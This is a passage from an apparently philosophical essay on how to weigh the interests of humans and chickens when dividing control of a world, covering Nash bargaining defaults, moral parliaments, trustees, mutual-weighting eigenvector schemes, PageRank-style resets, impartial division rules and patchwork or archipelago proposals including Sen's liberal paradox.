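Using everyone's worst option as the default avoids questions about history but rewards threats. Plan E was no worse for Priya than C or D but terrible for Tom. Once E sets the default, Tom will accept almost anything to avoid it. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* raises a related objection to the 0–1 scale, which also depends on the worst outcome and so seems open to extortion. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would consider only plans where no alternative is better for one person without being worse for another.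 In the garden, only A and B qualify, and A's chance falls back to 50%.

Another possible default is random dictatorship, in which each member has a chance of deciding everything. This assumes that someone has already set each member's chance, and it puts cautious people in a weak position, even though it looks even-handed. Suppose two rivals are dividing the world, and one values a share *s* at √s while the other values it at *s*. Each expects 0.5 from an equal lottery. The cautious rival will give up more to avoid the gamble, and under Nash's rule gets only 37% of the world. If the default were an equal split instead, each would keep half, since neither could gain without the other losing.

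An equal-shares default therefore protects the cautious, although it assumes a lot about what people are owed. If the two humans and two chickens each start with a quarter of the world, Bob's weights already apply before the bargaining begins. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) uses a similar default for a person unsure about morality. Each moral theory receives resources in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is, and bargaining starts from that division.

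### Which compromise people prefer

If people could agree to Nash's rule, they would presumably find its results acceptable. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested this in *Intuitions of Compromise* by asking people to advise an imaginary health department. Each question described three groups of equal size and three proposals that would change something such as the cost of a medical visit, the wait for an appointment or how long people live. Participants had to pick the "best compromise".

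In one example, the first proposal saves three groups 1, 101 and 101 dollars per visit, the second saves them 51 dollars each, and the third saves them 51, 1 and 1 dollars. The first has the largest sum (203, compared with 153 and 53), but the second has by far the largest product.

The researchers recruited workers in the United States through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. Only about 20% of applicants passed a test on reading charts. Each of the four versions of the main experiment had 102 participants, who saw a chart in which area represented the sum, a chart in which volume represented the product, both charts or neither. Where the two rules disagreed, each version collected 216 answers:

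| Charts shown | Chose the Nash product | Chose the sum | Chose the remaining proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% |

Random guessing would give each proposal 33% of the answers. The charts do not seem to have steered people towards the product, since it was most popular with those who saw only the chart designed to represent the sum. The result without charts is harder to interpret, because many participants may have struggled with the numbers. Even when both rules favoured the same proposal, participants without charts chose it only 42% of the time.

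These answers count against simply adding up benefits, but they don't show that people multiply them instead. Moore and colleagues also tested a sum with a penalty for inequality. People preferred the product wherever the two rules gave different answers, but at two moderate penalty sizes the rules gave the same answer to every question, so the experiment could not tell them apart. The word "compromise" may also have encouraged people to look for a proposal that gave every group something. They might have answered differently if asked which proposal did the most good.

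For a contractualist, popular approval is some evidence that people would not refuse a rule's results. But the participants were choosing for imaginary groups and had nothing to lose. They also did not have to decide what each group was entitled to without a deal, because the experiment fixed the starting point and every proposal improved on it. The survey therefore gives more support to multiplying gains than to any particular disagreement point, and most of the bias can enter through the choice of that point.

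### Bargaining between moral views

An agent that cannot negotiate with everyone might instead imagine a negotiation between delegates for different moral views. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops this idea of a moral parliament, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the agent thinks it is to be true. The delegates trade votes and propose compromises, then vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides.

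Newberry and Ord favour a voting method that gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. If no one makes a deal, the result is a random dictatorship, in which each delegate's vote adds the same small chance that its favourite option will win. Even a few votes might decide the outcome, so a majority cannot simply ignore a minority, and both sides have a reason to look for a compromise.

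They imagine Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% confidence in the view that only human welfare matters, 30% in a view that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in an absolute ban on pork. If the delegates for human welfare keep voting for the pie, it has a 40% chance of being chosen. But one dinner matters little to them and a great deal to the other delegates, so they might give up the pie in return for votes on something that matters more to humans.

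Such trades are possible only if the parliament considers several decisions together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who has equal confidence in two theories and must make two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give money either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. One theory gives most weight to extinction and the other to not killing. If Jenny applies Nash's rule to each choice separately, she tosses a coin for each, and the result scores 0 on average under both theories. If she applies it to both choices together, she refuses to kill and gives the money to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 out of 10 under both theories.

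Looking at the whole package is clearly better here, but no real agent can bargain over every decision it will ever make, and the result depends on how the decisions are divided into packages. This is one reason Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a version of adding up over bargaining. They also note that, if the theories' values are proportional to spending, splitting a charity budget between two causes is no better under Nash's rule than tossing a coin to decide which one gets all of it. They doubt that many people who want to split the money would be equally happy with the coin toss.

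Newberry and Ord describe the parliament as a "value-neutral crucible" for compromise. That may be true of its procedures, but the agent's opinions determine which views are represented. Chickens have no seats of their own, although views that give them weight may have some. If Alice is certain that her weights are right, every delegate in her parliament will support them, and no one will argue for giving chickens more weight.

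### Trustees for those who cannot bargain

The problem is worse when agents bargain for themselves. When the two rivals for control of the world agreed to split it, the third being got nothing. Suppose the rivals, who each valued a share *s* at √s and expected 0.5 without a deal, had included it as a full party with a default of 0. Nash's rule would then have multiplied three gains:

(√a − 0.5) × (√b − 0.5) × √c

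The product is largest when each rival gets 4/9 of the world and the third being gets 1/9. The third being has no power, and gets this share only because the rule lets it refuse a deal that gives it nothing. But each rival values 4/9 of the world at 0.67 and half of it at 0.71, so the rivals do better by agreeing without the third being, and in practice nothing stops them.

A comment on Garrabrant's post illustrates how strange it is to let power decide the weights. The commenter imagines a world in which 99.99% of agents are unfeeling machines that want only to make paperclips. If the machines have as much bargaining power as everyone else, others may have to make some paperclips to get their cooperation. If the machines are locked in a box, that reason disappears on many people's values. The commenter would still care about the boxed machines' wishes if the machines felt really sad about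 the shortage of paperclips. Bargaining power gives others a reason to satisfy someone's wishes, but it isn't why most people care about a chicken.

Some contractualists accept this consequence. Gauthier thinks of morality as a set of constraints that benefit everyone who accepts them, and he says that animals fall outside it. People who love animals can still look after them, just as Alice and Bob can give their chickens a tenth of what they have. But what the chickens get would then depend on the humans' tastes, and a being that nobody liked would get nothing, which is what a cosmopolitan wanted to avoid.

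Another reply is to have the parties agree without knowing who they will be, as Rawls does, and to let them turn out to be chickens as well as humans. This protects the powerless without requiring them to speak, but the parties need to know how likely they are to be each kind of being. Garrabrant doubts that an equal chance of being each person makes sense, because he thinks people exist to different extents, especially if we include people who may never be born. Another commenter on his post argues that the method seems neutral only because people do not notice their own assumptions about what counts as a person and what that person wants.

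Scanlon considers a more direct solution, which is to appoint a trustee for a being that cannot reason and ask whether the trustee could reasonably reject a principle on its behalf. This suits his version of contractualism better than Gauthier's. For Gauthier, agreement matters because everyone can benefit from it, and a trustee for a chicken has nothing to offer the others because the chicken cares only about itself. Scanlon thinks agreement matters because people should be able to justify how they treat others, so the chicken's inability to argue is no reason to ignore its interests.

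A trustee still needs instructions. A human client can correct a lawyer who asks for the wrong thing, but a chicken cannot, so someone has to decide what is good for it. Someone also has to decide what the trustee can fall back on if the talks fail, and how much the trustee's refusal counts. If each trustee has the same power as each human, the outcome depends on how many trustees there are. A party that could split into two copies, each with a full vote, would double its influence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that dividing the original party's power between the copies avoids this.

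Suppose each chicken has a trustee, all four members have a default of 0, and each values its own share of control at the square root of the share's size. If all four gains are raised to the same power, Nash's rule gives every member a quarter of the world, as Bob's weights do. If the power for a human's gain is ten times that for a chicken's, each human gets 10/22 and each chicken 1/22, as under Alice's weights. The rule ignores the scale of each member's utilities, so these results are the same whether a chicken gets as much welfare as a human from the same share or only a third as much. Alice and Bob could agree to appoint trustees and still disagree about how much bargaining power to give them.

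## The view that the members should weigh one another

Alice and Bob may never agree on how much power the chickens' trustees should have, but each already has an opinion about how much every member should count. Under mutual weighting, each member's weight should come from the weights that the members give one another, with the opinions of members who have more weight counting for more. Nobody outside the group has to supply a number, and no single member can impose one.

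The definition is circular. Bob's opinion of Alice matters only as much as Bob does, which depends partly on Alice's opinion of Bob, which matters only as much as Alice does. But many circular definitions of this kind have a definite solution. In 1949 John R. Seeley ranked children by popularity, making each child's rank depend on the ranks of the children who liked them. *Viscous democracy for social networks* (Boldi, Bonchi and colleagues, 2011) traces the method from Seeley to PageRank, the formula behind Google's early success, which counts a web page as important if important pages link to it.

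### Finding weights that balance

Each member's caring distribution becomes one row of a table, or matrix:

| Giver | Weight for Alice | Weight for Bob | Weight for chicken 1 | Weight for chicken 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10/22 | 10/22 | 1/22 | 1/22 |
| Bob | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Chicken 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chicken 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let cᵢⱼ be the fraction of its weight that member *i* gives to member *j*. The weights balance when, for every member *j*,

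wⱼ = w₁c₁ⱼ + w₂c₂ⱼ + … + wₙcₙⱼ

The right-hand side is everything member *j* receives, including what they keep. If all the members handed out their weight at once, each would finish with as much as before. Mathematicians call such a list of weights a fixed point, and an eigenvector of the matrix. One can usually find the weights by starting everyone with the same amount, letting each member divide theirs according to their row, and repeating the division until the numbers stop changing.

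It is simplest to begin with the humans as the only voters. They can still give control to the chickens, but the chickens have no say in the weights. Alice passes 10/22 of her voting weight to Bob, and he passes 1/4 of his to her. Since the chickens have no votes, whatever a human would give them stays with that human for now. If Alice's voting weight is *a* and Bob's is *b*, the two flows balance when

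10/22 × a = 1/4 × b, with a + b = 1

This makes *b* equal to 20/11 of *a*, so Alice has a weight of 11/31 and Bob has 20/31. Each then divides that weight according to their own caring distribution:

- Each human gets 11/31 × 10/22 + 20/31 × 1/4 = 220/682 of all control, or 32.3%.
- Each chicken gets 11/31 × 1/22 + 20/31 × 1/4 = 121/682, or 17.7%.

Bob has almost twice as much say as Alice because he passes less of his weight to her than she passes to him. He is not being selfish, since he gives half his weight to the chickens, but in this calculation giving weight to a chicken has the same effect as keeping it. If Bob ignored the chickens and kept three-quarters of his weight for himself, he would have the same 20/31.

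The humans could avoid this by weighing only members who vote. Alice and Bob each think the two of them should count equally, so each would give half the weight to the other, and each would have half the say. The result would be the same as when only the two humans voted, and each chicken would get 14.8% of control.

The balanced division of 32.3% and 17.7% matches the one an agent reached earlier by averaging Alice's and Bob's ratios while holding the value of a human constant. The two match because the balance makes Alice pass Bob as much as he passes her. Each of them treats the two humans alike, so each contributes 5/31 to every human, and their contributions differ only for the chickens. Alice and Bob have therefore used a human as the unit of value, although neither chose to.

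### Averaging opinions until they agree

The same arithmetic can describe people who change their minds. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a group that reaches agreement by repeated averaging. Each member starts with an estimate of some quantity and decides how much weight to give everyone's opinion, including their own. They each replace their estimate with their weighted average, then repeat the process with the new estimates. Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner developed this into a theory of rational agreement in *Rational Consensus in Science and Society* (1981).

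Suppose Alice gives 12/22 of the weight to her own opinion and 10/22 to Bob's, while Bob gives 3/4 to his own and 1/4 to hers. Their opinions about how much control each chicken should have converge quickly:

| Rounds of averaging | Alice's opinion | Bob's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 19.9% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 17.4% | 17.9% |

Both opinions approach 17.7%. The original opinions contribute to the final one in the proportions 11/31 and 20/31, which are the balanced weights.

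Lehrer and Wagner argued that refusing to average amounts to giving everyone else's opinion a weight of zero, which would be dogmatic. Their argument assumes that averaging is the only way to respect an opinion. Alice might listen carefully to Bob, change her mind as far as his reasons seem to justify, and then stop. If they disagree about a fact, she may have good grounds for stopping. Suppose she moves towards Bob because he knows more about chickens. Repeated averaging requires her to move towards him again in the next round, although neither has learned anything new about chickens.

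Repeated averaging can still lead a group to the truth. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied people who each receive an independent but unreliable signal about a fact and then keep averaging their neighbours' opinions. In a large society, they all approach the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks to nothing as the society grows. Bob's 64.5% would be a poor sign if he and Alice were estimating how much a chicken can feel.

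The procedure is easier to defend when people disagree about values, because there may be no fact for them to get wrong. If they care more about agreeing than about getting their own way, they have a reason to continue until they agree. A friend who hardly moves during a discussion about where to eat may also care a lot about the choice, and then it is reasonable for the others to give in. But the friend might just be ignoring everyone else, and the numbers would be the same. Bob's advantage over Alice comes from having more beings to care about, not from a stronger preference or indifference to hers.

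Mutual weighting also uses one number for both how much control a member should have and how much its view of the other members' weights should count. Alice thinks that a chicken should have 1/22 of all control, which is a view about how much say it should have over its own life. She can think this and still give no weight to the chicken's view of how much Bob should count. Similarly, parents can give each child a bedroom without letting the youngest decide who gets which room. The members could use separate numbers for control and judgement, but they would then have to agree on whose judgement counts, and Alice and Bob might leave the chickens out.

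### Virtue by headcount

In *Eigenmorality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the method to try to measure how moral each person is. He starts from the idea that a moral person cooperates with other moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. Everyone begins with the same number of credits and earns more by being kind to people who have many. After enough rounds, people's credit totals settle down relative to one another, and these relative totals serve as their moral scores.

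Aaronson's former student Tyler Singer-Clark tried this on a tournament of computer programs playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses every round whether to cooperate or defect. A program that always cooperated came top when he measured kindness on a scale from 0 to 1, but scored below the median on a scale from −1 to 1, where a player can gain credit by defecting against bad players. The programs behaved the same way in both cases, so whether unconditional kindness counted as a virtue depended on where he set zero on the scale.

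Aaronson points out a worse problem. Suppose 98% of people are always kind to one another and always cruel to the other 2%, whom they recognise by some trivial feature such as a long nose. The 2% are kind to one another and cruel to the 98%. On both scales, the majority score as almost perfectly good and the minority as almost perfectly evil. With 100 people and the scale from 0 to 1, each member of the majority has 98 credits after one round, and each member of the minority has 2. After two rounds they have 9,604 and 4. Both groups follow the same rule, and the majority score higher only because there are more of them.

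Mutual weighting does better here at first, because every member has the same total weight to give. If each group gives weight only to its own members, neither can gain from the other, and everyone keeps 1%. But the minority then has nothing to gain from being generous. If a persecuted minority showed goodwill by giving its persecutors 1% of its weight in each round, and got nothing back, it would have 37% of its original weight after 100 rounds and eventually none.

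Aaronson accepts that no such formula can be the ultimate basis of morality, because choosing among its versions is itself a moral judgement. He compares the formula to Google's ranking, which is useful even though its engineers needed some idea of importance to design it. That defence is stronger for a search engine, whose users can ignore a bad result, than for a rule that sets how much control each being gets.

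### Members that give nothing back

Alice and Bob avoided a larger problem by not letting the chickens vote, because mutual weighting among all four members would eventually give the chickens all the weight. If the four start with equal weights and divide them according to their rows, the first round gives the same result as the earlier vote among all four, with 17.6% for each human. Each further round cuts the humans' weights to 70.5% of what they were, so after ten rounds each human has about 0.75%.

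This follows because, when the weights balance, each member receives as much weight from the others as it gives them. A chicken gives none, so it can balance only when it receives none, which happens only when Alice and Bob have no weight left.

In the mathematics of such networks, an absorbing set is a group of members who give no weight to anyone outside the group. If every other member passes some weight to an absorbing set, directly or through a chain, the absorbing sets end up with all the weight. Each chicken is an absorbing set by itself, so any division of the total weight between the two chickens satisfies the equation. They get half each only because they started with equal weights and the humans treated them alike.

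*Naïve Learning in Social Networks* (Jackson and Golub, 2007) shows exactly which networks lead beliefs to converge under repeated averaging. Some do not. For example, if two members each give all their weight to the other, and one starts with 70% and the other with 30%, they swap these weights in every round forever.

A member can end up with almost all the weight without being completely selfish. Suppose two members, A and B, exchange weight in rounds. In each round, A gives B a fraction *p* of its weight and B gives A a fraction *q* of its own. The flows balance when A has q/(p + q) of the total and B has p/(p + q). If A gives away half and B gives away 1%, B ends up with 0.5/0.51, or about 98%.

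Groups can do the same. Suppose Alice and Bob are joined by Carol and Dean, who care only about each other. Carol and Dean each keep half of their own weight and give the rest to each other, so neither is selfish by the usual standard. But together they form an absorbing set. If Alice and Bob pass them even 1% of their weight per round, Carol and Dean will eventually have all of it.

### Voting only on other people

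Simply banning members from voting for themselves is an obvious response, but it produces odd results. If Alice and Bob have equal votes, Alice gives 10/12 of hers to Bob and 1/12 to each chicken, while Bob gives 1/3 of his to each of the other three. Bob then gets 41.7% of control and Alice gets 16.7%, although both think they should have equal control. Alice gets less because Bob, the only person who can vote for her, gives the chickens more weight than she does.

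The economists de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008), in *Impartial division of a dollar*, avoid this by asking each member only how much the others deserve relative to one another, such as that Bob deserves twice as much as Carol. Members' reports cannot affect their own shares. If some division is consistent with every report, the group adopts it.

With three people, these conditions leave only one possible rule. Suppose that:

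- Alice reports that Bob deserves twice as much as Carol.
- Bob reports that Carol and Alice deserve the same.
- Carol reports that Alice and Bob deserve the same.

No division fits all three reports. But Alice's report cannot affect her own share, so she must get what she would have got if her report had fitted the other two. She would then have said that Bob and Carol deserved the same, and all three would have agreed on equal shares, so Alice gets a third. The same reasoning gives Bob 2/5 and Carol 1/4. These shares add up to 98.3%, so the rule leaves 1.7% of the dollar undistributed. It leaves something over whenever the three reports conflict.

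With four or more people, de Clippel and his colleagues can distribute the whole dollar. They split it into as many equal parts as there are people and assign one person to each part. The group divides each part without using the assigned person's report, and that person gets whatever is left over, so no one can increase their own leftovers by changing their report. In one version, a member gets nothing only if all the other reports agree completely and give it nothing. That would protect an unpopular being with a single ally better than a majority vote would.

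An agent cannot apply these rules directly to the two humans and two chickens. The rules allow some members who cannot judge others, but at least two members outside each pair must be able to compare that pair. The chickens cannot compare anyone, so nobody can compare Alice with Bob, and only Bob can compare Alice with a chicken. Someone must first decide who belongs to the group of competent judges that the rules require.

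They also remove the temptation to lie only for members who care solely about their own share. Suppose Alice and Bob each report that the other deserves 100 times as much as Carol, while Carol reports that Alice and Bob deserve the same amount. Alice and Bob get 49.75% each and Carol gets 0.5%, even though neither Alice nor Bob voted for themselves and each may sincerely love the other.

### Rewarding concern for others

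Another repair gives members voting weight in proportion to how much they care about others. Alice gives 12/22 of control to others and Bob gives 3/4, so they start with votes in the ratio 8 to 11. The chickens give nothing to others, so they have no vote. If the humans use these votes only once, each human gets 33.6% of control and each chicken 16.4%. If they repeat the process until their flows balance, Alice and Bob return to 11/31 and 20/31, because starting weights don't affect the balance between two members who each pass weight to the other.

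This view requires everyone to accept that a member's concern for others should earn it a say in setting the weights. It also measures concern by how much weight a member gives away, regardless of who receives it. If Carol and Dean had each given all their weight to the other, both would have scored 100%, compared with 55% for Alice and 75% for Bob. A member that cares only about itself could also score 100% if it were able to copy itself and gave all its weight to the copy.

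A more careful test would cover groups as well as individuals. Alice and Bob would first form a coalition, with a shared proposal that gives 35.5% of control to the chickens. Treated as a single member, this coalition cares about outsiders, so it can join a larger one. Carol and Dean can also form a coalition, but it cannot join a larger one because it gives nothing to anyone else. Repeating the test at each level would reveal closed groups whose members all look generous when tested individually.

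Thirty members can form more than a billion different groups, too many to test directly, so somebody would have to decide which coalitions to form first. The test also has no natural limit on who belongs on the list of members. A coalition of all humans that ignored every other animal would repeat the case of Carol and Dean on a larger scale. It would fail the test if chickens were on the list, but it would pass if the list contained only humans, because there would be no outsiders to ignore. A group can also pass a strict yes-or-no test by giving outsiders a millionth of its weight, so the members need to agree on how much concern is enough.

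They might instead take turns adjusting a provisional division. Suppose it starts by giving everyone a quarter, and each human can move it halfway towards their own proposal. Each chicken ends up with 19.9% of control if Alice goes first, but 14.8% if Bob does, because the last person to move has more influence. Anyone already satisfied with the provisional division also has the same advantage as the original chooser, since they have nothing to correct.

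### Returning part of the weight

PageRank solves the problem of absorbing sets differently. It models someone who follows links from page to page but occasionally jumps to a random page, so a group of pages that link only to one another cannot trap the person permanently. The equivalent for mutual weighting is to collect part of everyone's weight in each round and redistribute it equally.

With a reset of 15%, a common choice for PageRank, each human's weight *h* satisfies

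h = 0.15 × 1/4 + 0.85 × (10/22 + 1/4) × h

The first term is the human's part of the reset, and the second is what Alice and Bob pass to each human. The solution is about 9%, which leaves 41% for each chicken. A larger reset helps the humans, but if the reset is even, they can never have more than a quarter each. They can do better only if the reset itself favours them:

| How the reset divides the weight | Size of the reset | Each human | Each chicken |
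|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 15% | 9.3% | 40.7% |
| Equally | 50% | 19.3% | 30.7% |
| By Alice's weights | 15% | 17.0% | 33.0% |
| By Alice's weights | 50% | 35.1% | 14.9% |

Mutual weighting was attractive because the members' opinions could determine the weights without a starting point from outside. With a reset, someone has to choose both a starting point and how strongly it pulls the weights back. An even reset isn't neutral, though it may look neutral, because it permanently gives some weight to everyone on the list. This makes it a weaker version of Bob's rule.

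Boldi and colleagues propose a related method for voting in online communities. Members can vote directly or pass their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on again. A vote loses strength each time it is passed on, because someone may trust a friend without trusting the friend's friend equally. In their example, the member with the most direct supporters wins when a vote keeps 20% of its strength each time, but a different member wins when it keeps 90%. They point out that any two such members tie at some percentage in between. Whoever sets the percentage can therefore sometimes choose the winner.

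The argument from trust is harder to apply to the chickens. If Alice cares about Bob, and Bob cares about the chickens, she may trust his judgement about chickens less than his judgement about himself. But a chicken does not matter less just because the only person who cares about it is a friend of a friend.

### Those who cannot give and those who will not

A chicken and a miser can have the same row in the matrix, with 1 for themselves and 0 for everyone else. Mutual weighting and its repairs treat them identically, but the usual reasons for excluding a miser do not apply to a chicken. The miser could choose to give something to others, and losing a vote might persuade them to do so. A miser who controlled most resources might also use them to take the rest, or to end an arrangement that limits how much anyone can take. People who want that arrangement to last therefore have a reason not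 to strengthen those who would end it, even if they see no point in punishing them. A chicken did not choose to value only itself and has no plans to end the arrangement.

A member excluded from the vote can still get a share. The humans could refuse to let self-only members vote on the weights but still give them control over their own lives. This seems a reasonable way to treat a miser, who still has wishes. But the chickens would get whatever the humans think chickens deserve. A trustee might cast a chicken's vote and give some weight to the humans, but somebody would have to decide how much concern for humans to attribute to the chicken.

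It is also hard to tell why a member chose a particular row, especially once members know how the rule works. In the original two-person calculation, Alice would have 35.5% of the votes by reporting her views honestly. If she instead claimed to think that Bob deserved only 1% and she deserved the rest, while Bob stayed honest, she would have 0.25/0.26, or 96%, of the votes and of all control. She could then give Bob and the chickens exactly what she thinks they deserve. So even if Alice sincerely wants to act for everyone, she has a reason to hide it, and a stronger one if she expects others to do the same. If Bob made the equivalent claim, they would each have half the votes, and nobody could tell from their reports what either of them believed.

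A rule that rewarded concern for others would encourage people to fake it. Someone who wanted the whole world to be a garden could appear selfless by giving all their weight to keen gardeners. Examining the person's reasons might expose a crude scheme, but a clever one could be hard to tell from honest admiration for gardeners. The members could ban any calculation of how recipients will use their weight, but that would also hinder people who were trying to learn what others want. If members lost their votes for refusing to give weight to others, but not for being unable to, anyone who wanted to keep all their weight would have a reason to appear unable.

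## The view that people should get separate domains instead of one combined result

Under mutual weighting, members had a reason to hide their motives because everyone's report affected a single result that all of them had to live with. Some people would avoid a single result as far as possible by giving each person a domain, a part of the world where that person's wishes decide what happens.

Suppose three housemates are painting a flat. Two want red and one wants blue. Each spends most of their time in a different third of the flat and gains 1 if that third is the colour they want. Mixing the paints would produce a purple that nobody likes, for a total of 0. A majority vote would make the whole flat red, for a total of 2. Painting each third its occupant's colour would give a total of 3, and the two who want red would do as well as under the majority vote.

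Applying this reasoning to a whole world leads to what some cosmopolitans call a patchwork. People with compatible wishes run a region together, and its size depends on how much control they have in total. In a world of a million people, one person would hardly notice their effect on a blend of everyone's values, but could live exactly as they liked in a millionth of the world. A patchwork allows both exit (moving into a region of one's own) and voice (trying to influence what everyone shares). Someone's wish for forests in places they will never see has a slight effect where the people in charge are indifferent, but none where they object.

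### Communities under a common framework

The best-known political version comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argues in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that the structure of a minimal state is what can be saved from the utopian tradition. He thinks people differ too much for any one community to be ideal for all of them. Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) therefore describes his proposal as a "meta-utopia", in which the state protects everyone's rights and leaves people free to form whatever voluntary communities they like. Nozick distinguishes between planning a good society in advance, which he calls a design device, and starting with many candidates and eliminating the bad ones, which he calls a filter device. In his proposal, people do the filtering by trying communities and leaving those that disappoint them, so whoever runs the framework does not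 need to know which way of life is best.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas wants even less central authority. In *The Liberal Archipelago*, Kukathas (2003) describes a free society as a set of competing and overlapping jurisdictions with no hierarchy among them. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that the sea in this metaphor is the society and the islands are its associations. Each association's members make and enforce their own rules, and anyone who will not comply leaves or is excluded. Freedom of association can therefore benefit people who have no interest in freedom, because it lets them live by beliefs they may never have chosen.

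Kukathas denies that Nozick's framework is equivalent to a minimal state. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, Kukathas argues that communities that produce little surplus might not survive the state's taxes. He also points out that a state that guarantees the right to leave has to decide what that right requires.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives the centre rather more to do. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), he imagines a wizard who reveals an uninhabited archipelago and offers a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Each colony can be as strict or as permissive as its founders like. A united government, UniGov, stands above them all and has a short list of duties:

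- It stops colonies from invading one another.
- It stops harm that spreads between colonies, such as damage to the climate.
- It lets each colony keep out media and goods that it doesn't want.
- It gives anyone who wants to leave a free ticket.
- It enforces strict laws on raising children, and teaches every child about the other colonies.

UniGov also taxes people who enjoy a colony's expensive schools and then move away to avoid paying for them. Alexander thinks libertarians, conservatives and leftists could each see the archipelago as their own utopia. But they would all have to accept UniGov's list, which includes judgements about what counts as harm and what children need to know. Separate domains reduce the number of questions that everyone must settle together, but some remain.

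### Wishes about other people's domains

The housemates did better by dividing the flat because each cared only about their own third. Suppose instead that each of the two who want red loses *m* from any blue in the flat. Painting everything red still yields 2, but dividing the flat now yields

3 − 2m

This is more than 2 only when *m* is below 1/2. Even then, the two who want red would vote against dividing the flat, because each of them would get 1 − *m* instead of 1.

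With more objectors, smaller dislikes can outweigh the occupant's gain from the blue room. If 10,000 neighbours each lose 1/5,000 from knowing about it, they lose 2 in total, twice what the occupant gains. Someone who simply adds up satisfaction would therefore repaint the room, though no neighbour would feel much difference. A patchwork leaves it blue because outsiders' objections can't override the person in charge of the room. Supporters of a patchwork have to accept a lower total in such cases, so they need a reason to divide decisions into domains other than that it satisfies more wishes.

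Alexander wants separate domains because he thinks people would otherwise never stop fighting. He distinguishes a strict principle of harm, which forbids little more than violence and theft, from a loose one that also covers indirect harms, such as tobacco advertising that makes people more likely to smoke. He says hardly anyone accepts the strict principle, but the loose one lets each side argue that the other's way of life harms society. His archipelago is meant to reduce *m* by separating people who upset one another. This may work for someone who dislikes seeing blue walls, but not for someone who objects to hens being caged anywhere, because the hens are still caged however far away they are.

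Wishes of this kind can also set personal freedom against what everybody wants. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no rule for making social choices can meet three conditions at once:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever preferences people have. ("Domain" here means the range of preferences that the rule covers.)
- The Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society ranks it higher.
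- Liberalism: at least two people each have some pair of outcomes that society ranks as they do, whatever anyone else thinks.

In his example, two men called Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that was once notorious for its sex scenes. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) sets out their preferences:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
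| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Lewd would enjoy the book, but he would enjoy corrupting Prude more. Prude would rather read the book himself than let Lewd read it, because he thinks that is less dangerous (passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude*, 2009).

If each man decides about his own reading, society ranks "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it" because Prude does, and "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it" because Lewd does. But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so under the Pareto principle society must rank them that way too. Society's ranking is then circular, so whichever outcome it chooses, it ranks another one higher.

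Hillinger and Lapham replied that liberalism does not apply once one person's choices affect another's welfare. Sen (1971), in a reply also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, answered that such a liberalism would protect only actions that nobody objected to. It would add nothing to the Pareto principle and would not address privacy or minority rights. Sen seems right, because if anyone's dislike of the blue room were enough to remove the occupant's right to paint it, the occupant would lose the right just when they needed it.

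Defining freedom differently may not help either. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a republican account, on which people are free when nobody has arbitrary power over them. List (2004) argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* that this account is formally very similar to Sen's condition and leads to a version of the same paradox.

### Trading and waiving rights

Prude and Lewd could instead make a deal. If each exercises his right, Lewd will read the book. Both would rather that Prude read it, so Prude could promise to read it if Lewd promises not to. Nozick's answer to Sen allows such deals because he does not think that rights rank outcomes for society. Rights settle some matters, such as who decides what Prude reads, and people then choose among the remaining possibilities. The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that a person should waive a right when using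 it would lead to something worse for them. If Prude uses his right not to read the book, Lewd will read it, which Prude likes even less. Prude therefore does better to waive his right, which removes the circle.

The deal is easier to make than to enforce. Prude would have a reason to only pretend to read the book, and someone would have to make sure that Lewd did not read it in private. A liberal might reasonably refuse to supervise them and accept an outcome that both like less. This position no longer requires society to follow the Pareto principle, but it still allows people to act on it when they can agree and keep their word.

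In the flat, trade can produce the larger total whoever starts with the right to decide. Suppose *m* is 0.6, and the housemates can pay one another in something they all value equally. If the blue-lover controls one third of the flat, painting it blue costs the other two a combined 1.2. They could offer 0.55 each for red walls, and the blue-lover would accept, since 1.1 is more than the 1 that blue is worth to them. If the majority controls the whole flat, the walls are red and nobody pays anything. The walls end up red either way, but the blue-lover gets 1.1 in the first case and nothing in the second. The boundaries of the domains still matter because they determine who has to pay. Payment would be much harder to organise among ten thousand neighbours, and a chicken can neither agree to sell its rights nor refuse.

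### What the right to leave protects

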